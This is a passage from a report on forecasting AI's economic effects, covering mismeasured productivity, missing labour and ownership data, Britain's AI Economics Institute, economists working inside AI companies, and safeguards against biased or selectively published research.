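Statistics can also miss improvements in quality. Suppose a household pays $20 a month for an AI service that becomes twice as good in a year. Statisticians should treat this as a fall in price, but if they see only the $20, they record no growth. The mistake matters less when a firm buys the service, because better AI helps the firm produce more, and GDP includes the firm's output. But statistics can still miss the gain where output is hard to measure. If AI helps a doctor make fewer mistakes while seeing the same number of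 patients, most measures of output don't change.

Investment in know-how probably matters most for interpreting the current figures. In the economy of ten workers from the start of the report, suppose one worker stops making goods and spends a year working out how the others should use AI. Output falls by roughly her wage of $60 a day, from $1,000 to $940. Statisticians still count ten workers, so measured TFP drops by 6 percent. Her work is an investment worth $60 a day, but the accounts treat it as a running cost. When the new procedures raise output later, measured TFP rises too much, because no one recorded the investment behind it. This mismeasurement is one explanation for the J-curve.

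If American workers spend 1 percent of their time learning to use AI and reorganising work around it, measured TFP is about 0.6 percent too low. The formula gives a total gain from AI of 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026. Such unmeasured investment could therefore explain why productivity statistics show so little gain so far, but it couldn't hide the gain of about 14 percent that the formula gives for the extreme scenario by the end of 2029.

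### The data that would help most

American agencies already collect much of what forecasters need, but in separate datasets. The Census Bureau runs the surveys of AI use and holds records that link workers to their employers, but it hasn't joined the two. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that the linked records follow workers through unemployment and into their next jobs, with a delay of four to six months. However, the records give a worker's industry but not their occupation, so they don't distinguish an accountant from a cleaner at the same bank, except by pay.

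The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate records occupations, but it covers only about 65,000 households. Goldschlag says this is too few to study a group such as programmers aged 22 to 25. The survey has no questions about AI, so researchers match its occupations to ratings of how exposed each one is to AI, and in effect guess who uses it.

Most entries in the following table draw on Goldschlag's and Beech's accounts, but the rows on home use and ownership go beyond them. The times are rough guesses based on how quickly similar statistics appear.

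| What to record | Who holds it or could collect it | Assumption it would test | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' AI use, linked to their payrolls | Census Bureau holds both parts | Whether firms that use AI employ fewer people | About a year |
| Occupations in payroll records | State unemployment insurance offices; tax authority | Which jobs shrink as AI makes their tasks cheaper | One to three years |
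| How often firms use AI for each task, and what people still do | AI developers; the firms themselves | Diffusion share and automation share | Months for a pilot |
| Displaced workers' next jobs and pay | Census Bureau; national directory of new hires | How easily cognitive workers change occupation | Under a year, once records include occupations |
| Spending on AI, and hours spent on training and reorganising | Firms, through Census surveys | Gain per task after all costs; length of delays | Two years or more |
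| Who owns AI companies, chips and data centres, and who receives the profits | Tax authority; share registers; pension and investment funds | Who gets the extra capital income, and how much they save | One to two years for taxed income, longer for the rest |
| AI use at home | Government household surveys | Benefits outside GDP | About a year |
| New firms built around AI | Tax authority and Census Bureau, from business applications | Whether start-ups speed up diffusion | Months |

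Linking the Census Bureau's own records looks like the best place to start, because it requires no new survey. Researchers could then compare hiring before and after firms begin to use AI. That would directly test the Danish result in a larger economy, although firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. The yes-or-no question about AI use would also limit the comparison, unless the bureau asked every year how much firms use AI.

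Task-level data would be more valuable but harder to get. AI developers can see what users ask for, but only the firm using the AI knows whether someone checked the work and whether it still employs the person who used to do it. The Labor Department has begun to sign data agreements with technology companies, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). Agreements with developers alone would leave out the information that only firms using AI have.

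Data on displaced workers could improve quickly. Employers have to report each new hire within 20 days, and a national directory collects the reports. Combining the reports with data on occupations would show within months whether former office workers were becoming electricians, taking lower-paid office jobs or not working at all. Korinek and colleagues currently rely on data on job changes from 2010–19, when no technology was displacing cognitive workers on the scale of their extreme scenario.

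Data on who owns capital will probably take longest to collect. Tax returns show dividends and realised gains, but not the rising value of shares that people haven't sold, and some of the largest AI companies have spent years as private companies. Pension funds and foreign investors also make it harder to trace a data centre's profits to the households that eventually receive them. Without this information, economists can forecast how much income goes to capital but not how many people live on it.

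Some existing data are also at risk. Only 10 to 15 percent of firms respond to the Census survey of AI use, and response rates to Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys have fallen sharply. The annual Census survey of business spending was due to add a question on AI expenses for 2025, but the Census Bureau also planned to drop its details of software investment, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*. Much of firms' AI spending goes to software, so economists could lose the longer record they need to tell whether that spending is new or replaces spending on other software.

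## How can economists and AI researchers work together, and what could bias the result?

AI companies hold much of the data that forecasters lack, and most of the economists who could use it work elsewhere. The two groups have tried to solve this by writing research agendas, moving economists into the companies, working through a public institute and betting against each other, but only some of these efforts produce numbers that modellers can use.

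### Agendas and workshops

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large American network of academic economists, held the 2025 conference at which economists had to assume "a country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal and colleagues edited the resulting volume of sixteen papers, a few of which contain figures or mechanisms that forecasters could adopt. Manning and Aguirre count 7.2 million American workers who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton study AI suppliers with market power, which most of the models described so far leave out. If a country imports its AI from such suppliers, its workers can lose their jobs and pay high prices, so AI that raises productivity can still leave the country worse off.

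Besides growth and income distribution, the editors' separate research agenda covers innovation, decision-making power, AI safety and the transition. The agenda helps researchers choose questions, but it doesn't make their answers comparable. Tom Cunningham observed in his notes on the workshop that the field has no standard economic model and no standard measure of machine intelligence. Climate economists, by contrast, all measure warming in degrees, even though they disagree about the damage it does. Two economics papers can both assume transformative AI when one models a system that does a lawyer's work for $1 an hour and the other models a system that does it for $50.

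Smaller workshops ask participants to work through one scenario. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a meeting in Washington where more than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy considered a scenario for 2030 in which growth has nearly doubled and underemployment has risen from 8 to 14 percent. The policymakers predicted more unrest and thought retraining wouldn't be enough. Such exercises can reveal consequences that a model omits, but they don't show how likely the scenario is.

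### Economists inside the laboratories

An economist who works for an AI company can study how people use its products before outsiders can. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that Anton Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, now leads research at Anthropic. Such a position makes possible work like the 2026 scenario model, whose starting value for the affected share comes from records of Claude use.

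OpenAI hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. His team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8 to 13 percent of an eight-hour day. The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found savings of 1.4 percent of all working hours in late 2024. Both figures could be right if OpenAI's describes people who use AI a lot and the survey's includes everyone. A forecaster who applied OpenAI's figure to the whole workforce would get a gain six to nine times as large as one based on the survey.

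Microsoft has also brought in outside academics. University of Essex's *Essex Economists appointed fellows at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute* (2026) announces two fellows who will study AI firms and the transformation of work. Microsoft's listed projects include a study of competition between AI suppliers that uses evidence from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Such data show customers switching between suppliers, which no single supplier's records can show.

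### Britain's AI Economics Institute

The British Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched the AI Economics Institute (AIEI) on 8 June 2026. *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (UK government, 2026) describes it as the first government-backed institute of its kind. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. The institute supplies evidence and leaves policy to ministers.

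The two functions of the UK government's AI Economics Institute (AIEI) are to build evidence on how AI affects the British economy, including the necessary data and measurements, and to develop models and scenarios that connect AI's development and adoption to the whole economy. Its prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), criticises existing models for relying on untested assumptions about the pace and depth of adoption, elasticities of substitution, the movement of workers between jobs, and the response of demand. These are also among the weakest inputs to the 2026 scenarios. The prospectus calls for scenarios in which the economy adjusts in different ways, as well as at different speeds.

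The data plans could matter more than the models. So far, the government has promised only to explore getting access to records from the tax authority, HMRC, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and linking public data with private data, such as AI companies' usage records. HMRC's payroll records cover nearly all British employees. If researchers could join them to a record of which firms use AI, they could repeat the Danish study of young workers on a much larger scale.

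Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a joint statement with the government committing to "close collaboration" and to sharing insights about how people in Britain use AI, including by building on data they have already published. The statement doesn't oblige any of them to provide a particular record.

The UK government's separate *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026) covers firms that use AI. Signatories promise aggregated data, which may include examples of how they use AI, support their staff and redesign their procedures. The government will anonymise the data, and each firm decides what to provide. The number of signatories has grown from 33 at the launch to 37, including BT, HSBC and Rolls-Royce. At least ten sell software or computing services, and none is a hospital, school or supermarket. A firm whose AI project failed also has little reason to volunteer the details.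 Officials may therefore learn a lot from the agreement about how successful firms reorganise, but they can't use it to work out the diffusion share for the country.

| | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Collaboration, and a working group by the end of June 2026 | Joint statement |
| Firms that use AI | Aggregated data, and a review after six months, in early December 2026 | Agreement with 37 signatories |
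| Public records | Talks with HMRC and the ONS about access | No new access announced |
| Research | Models, scenarios and "selected analysis" for publication | A review and a pilot study from before the launch |
| Money | £10 million a year for work on jobs and industry | An extra £23 million announced for the institute |

The research in the table comes from the AI and Future of Work Unit, which became part of the institute. In January the unit published the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), which concludes that the evidence isn't yet clear enough to answer many of the most important policy questions. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes the pilot study, which aimed to measure how much AI raises productivity on common tasks in a representative sample of British workers. A representative sample is closer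 to what economists need than another trial with programmers, because it isn't limited to people whose work suits AI.

The £10 million comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the £23 million from a minister's answer to a member of parliament on 30 November, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026). The minister gave no period for the £23 million, so the two figures may partly describe the same money. Either sum could pay for useful measurements. For example, the experts' time for 44 occupations in the test for economists proposed earlier would cost about $920,000. The member had asked how the government was monitoring AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs, and the minister pointed to the institute, a taskforce and training schemes but gave no findings.

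### Access that depends on goodwill

The government modelled the AIEI on its AI Security Institute, which tests new AI systems for dangerous abilities. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. No law required the companies to cooperate, and Narayan credited the institute's technical skill. A committee member objected that Britain was relying on the companies' goodwill and that the institute had had too little time to test some models fully, which Narayan disputed.

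This precedent is encouraging, but companies have more to gain from safety tests than from economic research. Testers can find faults that a company would want to fix before release. An economist who finds that a product has replaced junior staff gives the company bad publicity and little it can use. But the government can offer companies economic data they lack, such as what displaced workers earn in their next jobs. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* shows that the two sides can at least agree to an exchange. They plan to share data, publish together and study AI's effect on economic activity.

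The AIEI also has conflicts of interest. On the day it launched, ministers announced more than £200 million to help Britain become the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. The October package that funds research on jobs also includes a biosecurity laboratory, for which OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Ministers who depend on these companies and have promised rapid adoption may not welcome evidence that people are losing jobs to AI. This makes the promise to publish only "selected analysis" look like a weak safeguard, though none of it shows that anyone has interfered with the institute's work.

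### "We Must Act Now"

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) introduces a four-sentence statement that Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham released in July 2026. The statement warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. The signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

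More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, initially signed the statement. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the total was approaching 2,000 within days, with signatories from the political left and right. Signatories from AI companies include Jeff Dean of Google, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Noam Brown of OpenAI. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's* notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is not among the signatories, and that the statement proposes no specific measures or timetable.

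Acemoglu signed the statement, though he expects AI to raise TFP by only about half a percent in ten years. Korinek, who co-wrote the simulation in which growth becomes infinite within six years, also signed it. Both could sign because the statement is about what AI "may" and "could" do. The signatures are therefore evidence that many economists take the possibility seriously, but almost no evidence of how likely they think it is.

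The economist John Cochrane objected to asking policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. That is a reasonable argument against steering AI now, but a much weaker one against studying it. Acemoglu signed mainly because he wants to steer AI. He thinks the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work. Many signatories would probably drop out if they had to agree on particular institutions.

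### Who gains from the findings

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees had left over the matter. One was Cunningham, now at METR. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) repeats OpenAI's reply that it had only expanded the scope of the economic research team.

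The WIRED report relied on four people close to the situation, and Gizmodo's summary doesn't identify a study that OpenAI held back, so outsiders can't judge how much the company suppressed, if anything. But Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert on damage control. Researchers in that position have reason to be careful even if nobody tells them to be. OpenAI had also disbanded the team's earlier group, which prepared for artificial general intelligence, in October 2024 and reassigned its economic research, Fortune (2024) reported.

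Readers can't correct for an AI company's interests by adjusting its forecasts up or down, because the direction of the bias isn't always clear. A forecast of large productivity gains attracts customers and investors, while one of large job losses may invite regulation but also makes the company's product look powerful. Anthropic published a scenario in which 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, which some readers see as candour and others as marketing.

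Company figures can also enter policy without their origin being obvious. In *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, Stan (2026) traces a number in the British government's 2025 AI action plan to a 2023 report that Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First. In that report, Public First said that AI could create more than £400 billion of value by 2030 "under the right conditions". The government's current central estimate is £120 billion, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. A minister confirmed the origin of the larger figure only after an opposition member asked about it.

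### One company's records

A company can publish everything it knows and still mislead forecasters, because it sees only its own customers. Suppose programmers and accountants earn the same in total. Programmers use one company's AI for 40 percent of their work and a rival's for 5 percent, while accountants do the reverse. From its own records, each company would estimate that people use AI for 22.5 percent of the work in the two occupations. If both companies publish and an economist averages their reports, the economist also gets 22.5 percent. The true share is between 40 and 45 percent, depending on whether people use both products for the same tasks. Someone has to combine the two companies' records task by task to find it.

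Data from outside the laboratories can serve as a check. Fortune (2026) describes a dashboard that Brynjolfsson is building with the payroll company ADP, which follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations in near real time. ADP doesn't sell the AI models whose effects the dashboard tracks. However, its clients aren't a random sample of employers, and their payrolls don't record who uses AI.

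Investment is another check, because building data centres costs a company far more than publishing an optimistic forecast. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, whose paper Windfall Trust summarises, calculate what the companies must expect if their spending is rational. In the most moderate case, GDP in 2030 is about 5 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. That falls between the modest and substantial scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. The calculation shows at most what the companies believe, and it overstates their expectations if they are building mainly to keep up with one another.

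### Errors that models share

Agreement among forecasts is a reason to trust them more only if the forecasters worked independently. Suppose each of ten growth forecasts has a typical error of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten has a typical error of about 1 point. If half of each forecast's error variance comes from an input they all share, the average has a typical error of 2.2 points, and averaging a thousand such forecasts would reduce it only to 2.1.

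Forecasters already borrow a lot from each other, as with Acemoglu's 23 percent. Official figures can make this borrowing hard to see. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister said in April 2026 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had estimated that AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy by 2030. In October, another minister gave the same range as the government's own assessment, so a reader could easily think that two separate estimates agree.

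Closer collaboration could make the problem worse, because few people work in both fields. Korinek and Brynjolfsson co-edited the NBER volume and co-organised the July statement. Korinek also co-wrote the scenario model, and Brynjolfsson runs the payroll dashboard. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the centre's co-directors, who include Johnson, among the statement's signatories. These people disagree about a lot, and a new field needs organisers. But if all the main projects started from the same scenario model, a mistake in its elasticity of capital supply would affect all their wage forecasts.

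Economists and AI researchers may also overlook the same questions. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), Diane Coyle complains that almost all economic studies of AI are about how it raises productivity, and few are about what people will want the higher productivity for. AI researchers know what systems can produce, so adding them to a team of growth economists won't fill this gap, but adding people who study hospitals, schools or household spending might.

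### Safeguards

**Outside access.** Statistical agencies already let approved researchers work with confidential tax and census records on secure computers, and staff check the results before release. A similar facility could hold usage records from several AI companies, sorted into the same task categories, so that researchers could combine them without seeing anyone's conversations. Getting companies to take part would be difficult. Britain could collect some of the data under existing law, which lets the Office for National Statistics require firms to answer certain business surveys. A compulsory question about how often staff use AI would also reach firms that wouldn't report their failures voluntarily.

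**The right to publish.** Selective publication can mislead even if every published result is reported accurately. Suppose AI has reduced employment in some occupations by 2 percent, and a company runs ten unbiased studies of the effect, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If it publishes only the five that find the smallest losses, they will show an average loss of about 0.5 percent. Contracts could give a company a fixed time to remove personal data and trade secrets, but no power to block a conclusion. A public list of studies that have begun would show readers how many were never published.

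If the terms are strict, a company that expects bad news can refuse to share anything. An institute that relies on the company's goodwill may therefore have to choose between better data and more freedom to publish. For questions about a company's own effect on jobs, the freedom to publish probably matters more, since payroll and tax records can replace some of the missing data.

Publishing a model's code lets critics change its assumptions. Economists tried GATE's most pessimistic settings and still got 10 percent growth, which exposed a weakness that would have been hard to spot from the equations. Open code doesn't help with inputs from private records, so modellers should also publish results that use outside estimates in place of those inputs.

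**Economists and AI researchers could record their forecasts in advance.** Anyone can explain a result once it is known. The bet on 15 percent growth avoids this because its terms are fixed beforehand, but it may not end until after 2033. Opponents could learn sooner from forecasts of the inputs. Under the rough calculation in the previous section, the diffusion share at the end of 2027 would be 13 percent on the modest path and 22 percent on the extreme one. If a survey with a standard error of 3 points found 20 percent, that result would be about 12 times as likely on the extreme path. Someone who considered only these two paths and had given the extreme one a 20 percent chance should raise that to 75 percent.

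To record such a forecast, the two sides would first have to agree on how to measure the diffusion share, which no official survey measures yet. They would also need a rule for handling changes in survey questions, because the Census Bureau's 2025 wording change raised reported AI use by about 7 points, almost as much as the gap between the two forecasts.
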